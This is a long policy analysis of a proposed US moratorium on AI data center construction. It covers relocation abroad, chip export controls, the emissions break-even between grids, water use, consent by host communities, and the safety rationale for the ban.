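The formula is only approximate for a change as large as a US ban, and it doesn't account for resources moving abroad. Leakage from a drilling ban depends on oil that other countries already have, because oil under Alaska can't move to Norway, whereas chips, money and engineers can leave the United States. If they did, foreign construction would respond more strongly to a price rise than it could with today's foreign builders alone, which makes the lower rows more plausible for a long ban.

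In the first two years, leakage would probably be closest to the top row's 10%, since foreign builders couldn't get land and power much faster however high the price went. That is within the earlier estimate that host countries could absorb 5% to 20% of blocked capacity by the end of 2028. Over five years, leakage depends more on how customers respond to higher prices. If AI laboratories kept buying compute at almost any price, leakage could approach the figure in the bottom row. That figure is above the 50% that host countries could absorb by 2031 under the earlier estimate, so power and permits abroad would then limit leakage.

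## Whether chip export controls or a tax could stop relocation

A data center in Alberta would be useless to an AI company without chips, and US export law covers nearly every advanced AI chip in the world, including those made in Taiwan. The moratorium bill would use that power to stop projects from moving abroad. Today's export controls are instead meant to keep chips from China, and they let most large American companies send chips to Canada, Malaysia or the UAE without a license. President Trump has threatened to tax foreign data centers, but he probably can't do so without Congress.

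### What section 4 would forbid

Section 4 of the U.S. Senate bill would require the secretary of commerce to ban exports of "computing infrastructure hardware" for use in AI data centers, or for training or running AI models at scale elsewhere. The ban would apply to every country without laws comparable to those that Congress must pass before construction can resume. The hardware includes chips and any product that contains them, such as computers, networking equipment and storage systems. Section 4 has no waiver for allies or exception for orders already placed.

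The export ban also has no end date. If Congress passed the required laws and lifted the construction freeze, the ban would still apply to countries that hadn't passed similar laws. American companies could build in the US again, but they couldn't equip a new site in Alberta until Canada passed such laws.

To qualify, a country would need its own versions of the laws the bill requires on AI approval, workers and data centers, whether or not Congress had passed the US versions. No country seems to have all of these. The European Union's AI Act will require checks on some high-risk systems before they go on sale, but companies will do most of the checks themselves. China makes companies register public chatbots and pass a security assessment before launch, but residents there can't veto a data center. The United States itself wouldn't qualify. Section 4 would therefore effectively ban exports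 of hardware for large-scale AI to every country from its first day.

The bill doesn't define "comparable", which gives the secretary of commerce some discretion. A secretary who wanted to help Canada could argue that its labor laws and the provinces' control over data centers are comparable, but Canada has no law on approving AI models, and that would be hard to explain away. It's also unclear whether the 20-megawatt threshold applies to exports, because the bill's definition of an AI data center applies only to the section on construction. An exporter couldn't be sure that a 5-megawatt site abroad was small enough to be exempt from the ban.

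### Chips made in Taiwan

Factories in Taiwan make most advanced AI chips, and a server containing them can go straight to Malaysia without entering the United States. Section 4 would almost certainly cover that shipment. It bans "reexport" as well as export, and in the 2018 export law it takes the term from, reexport includes shipping controlled goods from one foreign country to another.

The chips are controlled under the foreign direct product rule. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that the United States can claim authority over a product made entirely abroad if it depends on American technology or software, or on factory equipment designed in the United States. Nvidia's chips easily qualify because they are American designs. The Commerce Department's latest rule keeps the worldwide version of this control for AI chips, and a chip stays under it after a foreign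 company builds it into a server, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

Section 4 might not cover all the other hardware it lists. A Korean storage system with little American technology may fall outside US export law, and the Commerce Department might need to write a new rule to control it. This gap would hardly help a developer, since storage and network switches can't train a model without AI chips.

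### The Diffusion Rule and the Gulf licenses

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the current controls. In October 2023 it began requiring licenses to send advanced chips to many countries, including Saudi Arabia and the UAE. Officials would normally refuse applications for China and approve those for the Gulf, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023).

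The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published in January 2025, would have extended chip license requirements worldwide, with exemptions for 18 allies, including Canada and Finland. Large cloud companies could get a single authorization to build in most other countries, but they had to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied and partner countries (Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025)).

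The rule set a default limit of 790 million units of "total processing performance", Commerce's measure of a chip's computing power, for each country that was neither an exempt ally nor under an arms embargo. A government that made security commitments could get up to twice as much, according to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates 12 million units with about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, so the default limit was about 49,000 H100s per country. During a US construction ban, these limits would have limited relocation to Malaysia or the Gulf, but not to Canada.

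Companies never had to comply, because in May 2025, two days before the compliance date, the Trump administration said it would withdraw the rule and told officials not to enforce it. BIS did not formally rescind the rule until November 19, 2026, as announced in its *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls* (2026).

The older license requirement for the Gulf remained and slowed projects there, even though officials were supposed to favor approval. In November 2025 Commerce approved 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each for G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia, enough to fill a 100-megawatt data center in each country. G42 had wanted 100,000 a year. By July 2026 it had received only a first batch, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026).

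That month Commerce let the UAE government and certain companies receive AI chips in the UAE without a license (BIS, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE*, 2026). The companies include G42, its affiliate Core42, Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Approval for G42 and Core42, which are Emirati, ends on April 6, 2027, unless they become American companies first (Covington, *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility*, 2026). Saudi Arabia didn't get the same treatment, according to The Straits Times' *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips*.

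Just Security criticized the change because ending the licenses also ended their limits on Chinese companies' remote use of data centers in the UAE. Four months later, Commerce restricted remote use worldwide.

### The November 2026 rule

The interim rule that BIS released on November 16 deals mainly with Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad. They couldn't legally buy the best American chips, but apparently they could rent time on those chips in Malaysia or Singapore, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes. The rule requires a license to send advanced chips to any data center that gives companies based in China, or another country under a US arms embargo, access to more than 12 million units of processing performance. A group of linked data centers counts as one.

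The rule took effect on November 19, and BIS will accept comments until January 19. It also requires licenses for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that someone will pass the chips on. US-based companies are exempt if they report their shipments monthly, according to National Law Review. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that data centers in allied countries can still use American chips.

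Congress may add to these controls in the annual defense bill. As of December 1, lawmakers were circulating revised language from four chip bills, and both Speaker Mike Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, supported putting chip restrictions in the final text. One of the four, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or giving it remote access to them, according to Lau and colleagues. The act would not stop an American company from moving a project to Canada.

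### A 500-megawatt site in Canada, the UAE or Malaysia

An American company that wanted to build a 500-megawatt AI data center abroad would need about 175,000 Blackwell chips, based on the ratio the Commerce Department used for the Gulf approvals. The US government's current requirements depend on the country and on who buys the chips.

| Country | The US company buys the chips | A local company buys the chips and rents them out |
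|---|---|---|
| Canada | No license | No license |
| UAE | No license for the eight listed companies; others must apply | No license for G42 or Core42 until April 6, 2027, if all the end users are also approved; most others must apply |
| Malaysia | No license, but a monthly report | Probably a license, which officials would decide case by case |

In all three countries, the limit on serving Chinese companies also applies.

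A company building a new site in the UAE should plan to buy its own chips, because construction that began in January 2027 would finish in late 2028, long after G42's approval is due to lapse. Anthropic isn't on the list, so it would have to apply for approval or a license. The July rule gives the commerce secretary 30 days to decide on an application for approval.

The monthly report for Malaysia must name the companies involved, the destination, the type and number of chips, and a few other details. Filing it is a minor expense for a hyperscaler. If a US construction ban took effect without section 4, today's export rules would not stop Google from expanding in Malaysia or Meta from expanding in Alberta.

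Section 4 would close every route in the table on the day it became law. The company could finish its building and connect the power, but it couldn't legally import the chips. Meta's one-gigawatt campus near Edmonton would have the same problem. Canada could try to qualify by passing comparable laws, but the provinces control much of what the bill requires, so this might take years.

### Leakage below zero

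Section 4 would also block foreign data centers that companies were going to build anyway. In the earlier illustration, the United States adds 10 gigawatts a year, and all other countries except China add about 1.5. If section 4 worked perfectly and those other countries found no substitute for American chips, a US ban would stop 10 gigawatts at home and another 1.5 abroad. The leakage rate would be −1.5 ÷ 10, or −15%.

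If export controls covered every country, chips meant for American sites couldn't go to a French or Indian cloud company, so the ban on building would no longer free up chips for builders abroad. Nvidia and its suppliers would lose most of their customers at once. They might still sell replacement chips for existing American data centers, if the ban on upgrading allowed it.

That cost makes section 4 the part of the bill Congress is most likely to drop in negotiations. A senator who cares mainly about electricity prices has no reason to stop Nvidia from selling chips to Canada, and every chip company would have a strong reason to lobby against the export ban. If Congress dropped the ban but kept the construction freeze, companies could relocate under something close to today's rules. Commerce could still restrict more destinations, because the November rule lets it add countries to the license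 list, but the administration in office would decide whether to do so.

### Trump's "tremendous tax"

On November 20 Trump told reporters he wouldn't allow American companies to build data centers in other countries. He then said they could build, but "we're going to put a tremendous tax on them". He mentioned a project in Finland that his administration would not allow and admitted he hadn't yet told his own officials about the plan (Mollman, 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*). He gave no rate or starting date for the tax.

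The White House repeated the remarks in its summary of the press conference, but none of its releases that day set out a policy (Stan, *Trump says he will tax US companies that build data centres abroad*, November 21, 2026).

The Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and Trump named no law that delegates it to him in this case. A tariff wouldn't apply, since tariffs are taxes on imports and a building in Finland isn't an import. The Supreme Court also ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026) that one of the president's main emergency-powers laws doesn't authorize tariffs, as IBTimes UK pointed out. Trump's quickest legal way to stop the Finnish project would probably be to require a license for chip exports to Finland.

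Congress could pass such a tax, perhaps as part of a moratorium. The tax needed to keep companies at home depends on how long they expect the ban to last. The table extends the earlier Carnegie model example, in which a developer spends a year finding a foreign site, pays double for electricity and loses American tax breaks. It shows how much the developer would still gain by moving, which is also the smallest tax that would make it wait.

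| Expected length of the ban | Tax needed per gigawatt |
|---|---|
| 3 years | $3 billion |
| 5 years | $12 billion |
| 10 years | $31 billion |
| Permanent | $87 billion |

A tax of a few billion dollars per gigawatt could therefore lead companies to wait out a short ban instead of building abroad. If the ban had no end date, like the one in the bill, the tax would have to take a large part of the roughly $100 billion that the site is worth.

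American companies could also easily avoid a tax on owners by leasing. Anthropic, for example, is leasing a building in Nova Scotia that EverWind will own. Congress would have to tax leases too, and then purchases of computing power from foreign cloud companies, which would come close to a border adjustment. A foreign company serving foreign customers would still pay nothing, and it could buy the chips that American developers no longer needed. Export controls avoid this problem because they apply to the chip regardless of who owns the building.

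### Smuggling and the Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, has been accused of helping supply restricted chips to China. US Commerce Department agents investigated it for months on suspicion of smuggling, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. Commerce did not put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on its Entity List until November 23, 2026, according to Lau and colleagues. Suppliers need a license to sell controlled goods to companies on that list, and officials usually refuse to grant one.

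The case suggests that export enforcement can be slow even when investigators already have a suspect. Under section 4, the same agency would have to watch buyers in almost every country. Cloud companies in France and India, which can now buy chips legally, would have a motive to evade the controls, as only buyers in restricted countries do today. Ordinary servers and network switches would be the hardest to police, because section 4 bans them only for AI work and a buyer can lie about their use.

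But smuggling is a poor way to move a hyperscaler's projects abroad. A 500-megawatt site is visible from space, its 175,000 chips would need servicing, and its owner would be a listed company whose executives could go to prison. Smuggling could also become harder. Nvidia has begun to require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are, and the Chip Security Act, which lawmakers want to add to the defense bill, would make location checks mandatory. Smuggling might keep some foreign companies supplied under section 4, but it could hardly replace gigawatts of American construction.

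### Renting capacity and chips already abroad

An American company that couldn't send new chips abroad could still rent chips already there. Section 4 restricts shipments and transfers of hardware but doesn't stop anyone from using a foreign data center over the internet. Epoch AI estimates that countries other than the United States and China have received about a quarter as much AI compute since 2022 as the United States has. If American laboratories outbid local customers for that compute, their work would move abroad, but the foreign data centers couldn't legally add chips to meet the extra demand, so leakage in construction would stay low.

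The Commerce Department claims some power over how foreign companies use chips they already have. Under the November rule, a foreign data center needs permission if it starts to provide restricted computing access to Chinese companies after the chips arrive. Section 4 might work similarly, because a change of use inside a foreign country can count as a transfer. For example, a weather service in Norway might need permission to let an AI laboratory train on its machines.

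The legal basis for controlling rentals is shaky, though. BIS used to advise that providing computing power was a service outside its rules, because the customer receives no goods, software or technology. It had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, which suggests it doubted it already had enough, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS now says its 2023 rule covered such rentals all along. If a court disagreed, Chinese companies might again be able to rent the chips they can't buy. Section 4's ban on shipments would be much easier to defend in court, because Congress would have ordered it.

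Companies could also send chips abroad before the ban began. Congress would probably debate the bill for months, which would give a developer with a half-built campus in Alberta time to stockpile chips there and install them later. Installing its own chips in its own building, for the purpose it had declared, might not count as a transfer. The stockpile would lose value as newer chips came out, and few companies could store enough to last several years, but stockpiling would add to leakage in the first year or two.

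### Chinese chips as a substitute

If the United States refused to sell chips to Malaysia or Saudi Arabia, those countries could try to buy them from China, but China could supply few at first. In the illustration above, all countries outside the United States and China together add slightly more capacity than China does. Even if Chinese factories already made every chip that China installs, they would have to more than double their output to replace American chips in those other countries. They make only some of the chips China installs, and their chips are generally less capable than Nvidia's best.

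American companies would find it particularly hard to switch to Chinese chips. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that using certain advanced chips from Huawei, China's leading chip designer, anywhere in the world could violate US export rules. A hyperscaler would also have to rewrite much of its software. Chinese chips might therefore help other countries' own cloud companies grow, but they would do little for a developer that had lost its site in Texas.

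The danger is greater over five or ten years. Chinese manufacturers would gain customers in nearly every country and the income to build more factories. Chinese policy already favors domestic chips over American ones. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened the way to H200 sales to China in January. Lau and colleagues report that Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 11 but none had shipped, and that Nvidia has since said it halted H200 shipments to China. Section 4 would end these sales too, because China lacks the laws the bill requires.

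### Allies and leverage

Allied governments could retaliate. The United States depends on the Netherlands for the machines that print advanced chips, on Taiwan for the chips themselves and on South Korea for much of the memory used with them. None of these countries could easily stop supplying the American market without hurting its own companies. Governments could more easily retaliate by no longer helping with controls on China. The November rule depends on foreign data centers to check who their customers are. According to The Vanguard USA, Malaysia's trade minister said that month that data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. A government that had just lost access to American chips would have less reason to help.

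Purser's objection in Asterisk, that the bill would waste American control over chips, is strongest here. Malaysia might agree to track chips to keep buying them, but is much less likely to rewrite its labor laws. The usual reply is that the US also loses leverage by waiting, because China's chips improve every year. Just Security argues that the current administration gave away much of its control over computing in the UAE and got little in return. But that reply supports asking for something other governments could grant within months, whereas section 4 calls for a whole program of legislation.

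Enforcement would also depend on the president. The Diffusion Rule was official policy for 22 months, but nobody enforced it. Section 4 would be an act of Congress, which is harder to ignore, but a president who disliked it could appoint a commerce secretary who found many countries' laws "comparable".

A narrower export rule could prevent relocation while doing less harm to allies. The Commerce Department could let each country receive enough chips for the data centers it had planned before the US ban and refuse licenses beyond that. If this worked, leakage would be close to zero instead of negative, and Malaysia would keep Google's planned campus but gain none of the projects blocked in Ohio. The Diffusion Rule's country limits are a precedent for counting chips this way. Officials would still have to decide which plans were real, and every host government would have a reason to exaggerate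 its own.

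## What relocation would do to emissions, water and host communities

Noise and water shortages affect the people who live near a data center. Carbon dioxide spreads through the atmosphere, so a ton emitted in Malaysia warms the climate as much as a ton emitted in Georgia. A ban that sent data centers abroad could help people who live near the planned US sites without reducing warming, and could even make warming worse. The effect on the climate would depend on how much construction moved and how dirty the electricity was where it went.

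### The break-even leakage rate

Suppose a ban stops a data center that would have used E kilowatt-hours of electricity a year. The US grid emits u grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour and the host country's grid emits h grams. If the leakage rate is L and a relocated data center uses as much energy as the one it replaces, the ban avoids E × u grams at home and adds L × E × h grams abroad. World emissions fall when

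L × E × h < E × u

E cancels out, which leaves

L < u ÷ h

The US grid emitted 384 grams per kilowatt-hour in 2025, according to *United States of America*, a profile by the energy think tank Ember. *Global Electricity Review 2026* (Fulghum, Suarez and colleagues, 2026) gives 670 for India, so the US figure is 57% of India's. If every project that left went to India, a ban would cut world emissions as long as developers built less than 57 megawatts there for every 100 megawatts the ban stopped.

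When the host country's grid is cleaner than the American one, the break-even rate is above 100%, so emissions fall even if every project moves. A one-gigawatt site running all year causes about 3.4 million tons of emissions on the average US grid and 0.5 million in Finland. Moving it to Finland would save 2.9 million tons a year, compared with 3.4 million if it were canceled.

The table uses figures from Ember and the International Energy Agency (IEA). Ember's figures for the other countries come from a directory by Inzonex that republishes Ember's data. The entries used are *Power plants in Canada* and those for Finland, Brazil, Mexico, Malaysia, the UAE and Saudi Arabia. The figures are for 2025, except the UAE's and Saudi Arabia's, which are for 2024. The IEA figures come from ABB's *2025 Electricity Emission Factors* (2025).

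| Country | Ember, grams per kWh | Break-even leakage | IEA, grams per kWh | Break-even leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 384 | | 331 | |
| Finland | 57 | 674% | 42 | 797% |
| Brazil | 110 | 349% | 66 | 503% |
| Canada | 191 | 201% | 119 | 278% |
| UAE | 468 | 82% | 358 | 92% |
| Mexico | 474 | 81% | 421 | 79% |
| Malaysia | 602 | 64% | 615 | 54% |
| India | 670 | 57% | 747 | 44% |
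| Saudi Arabia | 692 | 55% | 597 | 55% |

Most of Ember's numbers are higher, probably because they cover lifecycle emissions (Our World in Data, *Lifecycle carbon intensity of electricity generation*, 2026), including those from producing the fuel and building the power plant. The IEA factors in ABB's list cover only carbon dioxide and are probably a little older, since IEA's *Electricity 2026* (2026) puts India at 695 grams in 2025. Both sets put the same three countries above 100%.

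By this simple calculation, a ban would probably cut world emissions. Leakage after China's mining ban was between a third and a half, and host countries could probably absorb 18% to 50% of blocked US capacity by the end of 2031. Emissions would rise only if leakage were at the top of that range and nearly all the relocated capacity went to India, which has the only break-even rate in the table below 50%.

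Developers would spread their projects over several countries. Suppose they followed the upper five-year estimates for each region, with the Gulf's share going to the UAE, Asia's split evenly between Malaysia and India, and Latin America's between Brazil and Mexico. By Ember's figures, the relocated sites would emit an average of about 386 grams per kilowatt-hour, almost exactly the US average. At 50% leakage, the ban would then cut global emissions by half as much as it cut US emissions.

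### Why the average grid is the wrong guide

To supply a new data center, some power plants run harder, and companies build others that they wouldn't have built otherwise. These plants may be much dirtier or cleaner than the grid average. The site may also burn its own gas, need more cooling or take clean power that someone else would have used.

Each row below changes one assumption in the simple sum, using the IEA figures. The power sources and cooling needs are illustrations, not forecasts.

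| Changed assumption | Host | Simple break-even | Corrected break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Canadian site runs on an efficient gas plant | Canada | 278% | 96% |
| The US site would have used 60% new solar power and 40% efficient gas power | Malaysia | 54% | 22% |
| The US site would have used power from old coal plants | Malaysia | 54% | 162% |
| The US site would have burned gas in simple turbines | Mexico | 79% | 120% |
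| The Malaysian site needs more cooling | Malaysia | 54% | 46% |
| The Finnish site uses power that Estonia would have bought | Finland | 797% | 73% |

**Canada.** Low-carbon sources supply 77% of Canada's electricity, but most of its planned data centers are in Alberta, where developers are turning to gas. RBC, a Canadian bank, says Alberta and Saskatchewan both see gas as central to expanding their grids. Meta's project near Edmonton will need 150 million cubic feet of gas a day, which emits roughly 8,200 tons of carbon dioxide when burned. If that gas powers a one-gigawatt site all day, the site emits 343 grams per kilowatt-hour, nearly three times the IEA's average for Canada and slightly more than its average for the US. Moving a data center from an average US grid to gas power in Alberta would therefore raise emissions a little, although comparing the two national averages suggests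 a cut of almost two-thirds.

Even provinces with clean grids may use gas to supply a new site. Ontario gets 84% of its electricity from carbon-free sources, but gas plants usually respond when demand changes at short notice, according to TAF (2025), a climate organization in the Toronto area. Emissions from electricity used in and around Toronto nearly doubled between 2020 and 2024.

British Columbia's main grid emits about 23 grams per kilowatt-hour, while the province's small Fort Nelson grid emits 531 (Government of British Columbia, *Electricity emission intensity factors for grid-connected entities*). The province imported more power than it exported in 2023 and 2024, by an average of 10,700 gigawatt-hours a year. A one-gigawatt site would nearly double those net imports unless the province built new power plants, and some of the power would probably come from American states.

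**The United States.** The effect on emissions depends most on what power the blocked American sites would have used, because that changes the break-even rate for every host. Ember reports that solar met more than 60% of the growth in US electricity demand in 2025. If a blocked data center would have drawn 60% of its power from solar farms built to supply it and the rest from efficient gas plants, the ban would avoid only 137 grams of emissions per kilowatt-hour. World emissions would then rise if a third of the construction moved to Malaysia.

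But US coal-fired generation also grew, by about 13% in the first ten months of 2025 compared with a year earlier, and the United States was the only major power market whose electricity became more carbon-intensive (Reuters' *US coal binge helps Asia pull ahead of the West* (2025)). Old coal plants emit about 1,000 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. If a ban led these plants to run less, it would cut world emissions even if every project moved to Malaysia.

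Coal and gas are probably the better guide to emissions for the first few years. An existing coal plant can burn more coal within days, while developers would probably have built most of the solar farms now under way anyway, for other customers. Later, emissions depend more on what utilities would have built for the data centers. George and colleagues found that old coal plants supplied most of the new demand from US cryptocurrency mining, which supports this short-term view, though that result may partly reflect the mix of plants in the states where miners settled.

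**Malaysia.** Grid electricity in Peninsular Malaysia, which includes Johor, emitted 740 grams per kilowatt-hour in 2024, compared with 199 in Sarawak, on Borneo, according to the Energy Commission's *Grid Emission Factor (GEF) in Malaysia, 2022-2024 (Provisional)* (2026). With Ember's US figure, the break-even rate is about 52% for Johor and 193% for Sarawak.

Johor's power is unlikely to get much cleaner soon. TransitionZero, a climate analytics group, projects that gas plants on the peninsula will run at 66% of their capacity in 2029, up from 38% in 2025, and that fossil fuels will still provide 88% to 92% of generation. The IEA expects the carbon intensity of Southeast Asia's electricity to fall by only 0.7% a year until 2030, compared with 3.2% in the United States. If Malaysia follows the regional trend, its break-even rate in the Ember column would drop from 64% to about 56%. India's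 rate would hardly change, because its grid should get cleaner about as fast as the US grid.

**Brazil.** In a dry year, Brazil's dams produce less electricity and fossil-fuel plants make up part of the difference. Fulghum and colleagues report that hydropower output fell by 25 terawatt-hours in 2025. Lower hydropower output also helped raise Brazil's power emissions by 8 million tons in 2024 (GreenTech Lead's *Brazil’s power demand surges in 2024, met largely by solar and wind*). A one-gigawatt site would need about 9 terawatt-hours a year regardless of rainfall. In dry years its emissions could be well above the Brazilian average, although new wind and solar farms would lower them.

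### Gas on the site, cooling and borrowed clean power

The calculation also changes for American sites that burn their own gas, such as xAI's in Tennessee. A simple gas turbine turns a little over a third of the fuel's energy into electricity and emits about 500 grams per kilowatt-hour. Larger plants use the waste heat to drive a second turbine, which is why Meta's figure is lower. Moving a site to Mexico and running it on average grid power there would lower world emissions if the site would otherwise have used simple turbines, but raise them if it would otherwise have used average US grid power. If the site burned gas in the same kind of turbine in both countries, the two grids wouldn't matter and the break-even rate would be 100%.

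Hot climates usually raise emissions, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, and removing that heat takes more energy when the air outside is warm and humid. The cooling row in the table assumes that cooling and other overheads add 15% to the computers' electricity use in the United States and 35% in Malaysia. The real gap may be smaller, because many AI chips now use liquid cooling that works with fairly warm water, and parts of the United States, such as Texas, are also hot.

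Moving to a clean grid may also fail to cut emissions if that grid has little power to spare. Google has agreed to buy nuclear power from Finland's Loviisa plant that other customers now use. If Finland exported less power to Estonia as a result, and Estonia replaced it with power that emitted the Estonian average of 454 grams per kilowatt-hour, moving a site from the average US grid to Finland would raise emissions instead of cutting them by seven-eighths. This is an extreme case, since Finland could also build wind farms or use less power elsewhere.

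A new data center in Finland might barely change total emissions under the European Union's carbon market. The EU limits the number of emission permits, so if the data center makes a power plant burn more fuel, that plant needs permits that another company would have used. The offset isn't exact, because EU rules cancel some surplus permits and governments can change the cap. None of the other hosts in the table has a carbon market with a comparable fixed cap on power-plant emissions.

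Companies often reply that they buy as much clean power as they use. In Malaysia they can do this with certificates matched to their electricity use over a whole year, so a company can claim solar power for a chatbot that ran on coal at night. TransitionZero's *Malaysia could save RM3 billion a year* (2025) recommends matching each hour of use with clean generation in the same hour, and estimates that this could cut emissions by up to 1.8 million tons. A purchase helps the climate most when it pays for a plant that nobody would otherwise have built, so a certificate from an old dam probably changes little.

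### Water use and blackouts in Querétaro

Water has no break-even rate like the one for carbon, because a liter saved in Ohio doesn't replace a liter used in central Mexico. Moving a site from Arizona to Finland would probably reduce water stress, while moving it from Ohio to a dry part of Mexico would add to it.

How much water a site uses depends on its cooling. Evaporating one liter of water removes about 0.67 kilowatt-hours of heat. A one-gigawatt site cooled entirely by evaporation would need about 36 million liters a day, the same amount as 180,000 people using 200 liters each. A sealed system that cools its water with outside air consumes almost no water on site, but it usually needs more electricity, especially in hot weather. In Malaysia, saving water this way could therefore raise emissions.

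The New Republic describes the cause of Querétaro's blackouts and water restrictions as contested. Data centers and old infrastructure may both be to blame. Rapid growth in data centers has plausibly added some strain to the grid, but the timing alone doesn't show how much they contributed to either problem.

Operators say new cooling technology has greatly reduced their water use. That could well be true, but they don't have to publish figures that residents could check. According to a 2025 IEA report cited by The New Republic, Mexico did not require data centers to report their emissions, electricity use, or energy and water efficiency. Settling the dispute would take meter readings from each site and records of local outages and water supply from before and after it opened.

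Leasing makes responsibility harder to trace. An American company may rent space in a building owned by a firm such as Equinix or Digital Realty, and residents may complain to the landlord, though the tenant decides how much computing to do, which strongly affects how much power and cooling the building needs.

Promised help doesn't always last either. In 2021 and 2022, Microsoft worked with the UN agency UN-Habitat on ways to improve life in rural communities in Querétaro. Media reports later found that the projects were incomplete and that nobody had explained why, according to The New Republic.

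### Indigenous consent in Chile and Brazil

Indigenous leaders in the Brazilian state of Ceará say nobody consulted them before construction of a data center began on their land. Indigenous leaders in Chile made a similar complaint about a Google facility in 2024.

Chile and Brazil have both ratified the International Labour Organization's Convention 169, which requires governments to consult Indigenous peoples about measures that may affect them directly, with the aim of reaching agreement. The convention doesn't give them a general veto over projects. The United Nations declaration on Indigenous rights uses stronger language about consent but isn't a binding treaty. The New Republic therefore simplifies the law when it describes free, prior and informed consent as a right that international law guarantees.

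The community might be right that the state failed to consult it, even if the developer had every permit the state required. In Ceará, the facts to establish are whose land it is, when officials first contacted the community and whether its answer could have changed the project. The community leaders' statements are good evidence that they object, but a court would also need the permit records to decide whether anyone broke the law.

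### What host governments hope to gain

Host governments have their own reasons to want these projects. Latin America has few companies that could build frontier AI systems, and working closely with Chinese companies could anger Washington, so data centers owned by American companies are the most practical way to get advanced computing into the region soon. In 2024, Google announced a data center in Uruguay worth about $850 million. Brazil's REDATA proposal would reserve 10% of processing capacity for the domestic market, so Brazilians would get computing power as well as investment.

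The Gulf states hope AI will bring in income as the world uses less oil. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, Saudi Arabia has moved resources from Neom, its planned $500 billion city, to AI infrastructure, and the UAE has set up a $100 billion investment vehicle called MGX. Officials elsewhere usually stress construction work, tax revenue and new power supplies.

Some of these benefits are more dependable than others. A new power line or water plant can serve other customers if the contract allows it. Construction jobs are temporary. Tax revenue depends on how much the government gave up to win the project. India, for example, offered a tax holiday.

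Governments also compete for data centers, which weakens their bargaining position. If Brazil insists on its 10% share, a developer can compare its terms with Chile's or Mexico's. The New Republic likens the possible result to the *maquiladoras*, assembly plants that American manufacturers built along the Mexican border from the 1960s onward. Mexico supplied the labor while the profits went to the United States. Countries hosting data centers would supply land, water and electricity. The comparison may be too harsh where a government taxes the site and gets computing power from it, but it fits where a government waives the taxes and receives little else.

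The benefits and burdens of data centers also fall on different people. Malaysia's finance ministry may gain from a campus in Johor while nearby households compete with the campus for water. Ember projects that Malaysian data centers will use 68 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, about 30% of national demand, up from 8.5 terawatt-hours in 2024 (W.Media's *Malaysia’s power demand from data centers projected to rise 7 times* (2025)). That growth doesn't depend on a US ban, and relocated American sites would add to it.

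Microsoft has promised to pay the full cost of its data centers' power so that they don't raise local bills, and to train local workers. In March 2026 it also said it would stop routinely using the secrecy agreements that had kept communities from learning about proposed sites. If Microsoft kept these promises abroad and published evidence that it had, it would address several of the complaints from Querétaro. Uniform standards for all companies would extend these duties to its competitors.

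### How a ban could work for Americans and still export the harm

If a developer cancels a campus in Georgia and builds the same one in Johor, people in Georgia avoid the noise, the water use and the new power lines. The local utility doesn't need to build a gas plant for the campus, so its other customers can't be left paying for one. Supporters of the ban who wanted only these local benefits would get them even if every canceled campus were built abroad, a leakage rate of 100%.

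Ohio households would almost certainly face less pressure on their electricity bills from a data center in Malaysia than from one in Ohio, but the overall gain for American ratepayers might be smaller than that comparison suggests. Mexico imports most of its natural gas from the United States, so a data center in Querétaro could still push up the price of gas that American power plants burn. A site in British Columbia could compete with customers in Washington State for electricity. Keeping a data center in the United States can also lower other customers' bills if the grid has spare capacity and the data center pays its share of the grid's costs.

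The local benefits of a ban don't help with climate change, which is also among Food & Water Watch's reasons for wanting one. Stopping a campus in Georgia protects Georgia from warming only if world emissions fall. If the campus moved to Johor and ran on coal power there, its former neighbors would have less noise, but its emissions would still warm their climate slightly.

Critics also object that a ban would shift the local harm to people with less power to resist it. One reply is that an American town isn't responsible for what Malaysia chooses to accept, just as it may refuse a landfill without finding out where the trash will go. Another is that host governments invite these projects, and assuming they don't understand their own interests would be patronizing.

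That reply is convincing when people living near the site have a real say. It is much weaker in Ceará, if the Indigenous leaders' account is right, or in Querétaro, where residents can't find out how much water the data centers use. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill would freeze US construction until American communities could refuse a data center. Supporters who think Americans should have that right have little reason to think it matters less for communities abroad.

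The bill's export ban partly addresses the risk that a freeze on construction would move harm abroad. If the export ban worked, most of the harm would not move. If Congress dropped it but kept the freeze, whether harm moved abroad would depend on where the data centers went. For example, moving a site from a dry American county to a Finnish town that wanted it could leave both places better off.

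## What relocation would do to the safety case for a ban

Moving a planned campus from Georgia to Malaysia would spare people in Georgia the noise, but not the risk from a dangerous AI model.

Sen. Bernie Sanders's office says the ban's aim is to slow AI down and "give democracy a chance to catch up". The findings in the U.S. Senate bill include an estimate by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will wipe out humanity. The bill's condition that the government approve AI products before release is partly meant to protect "the future of humanity".

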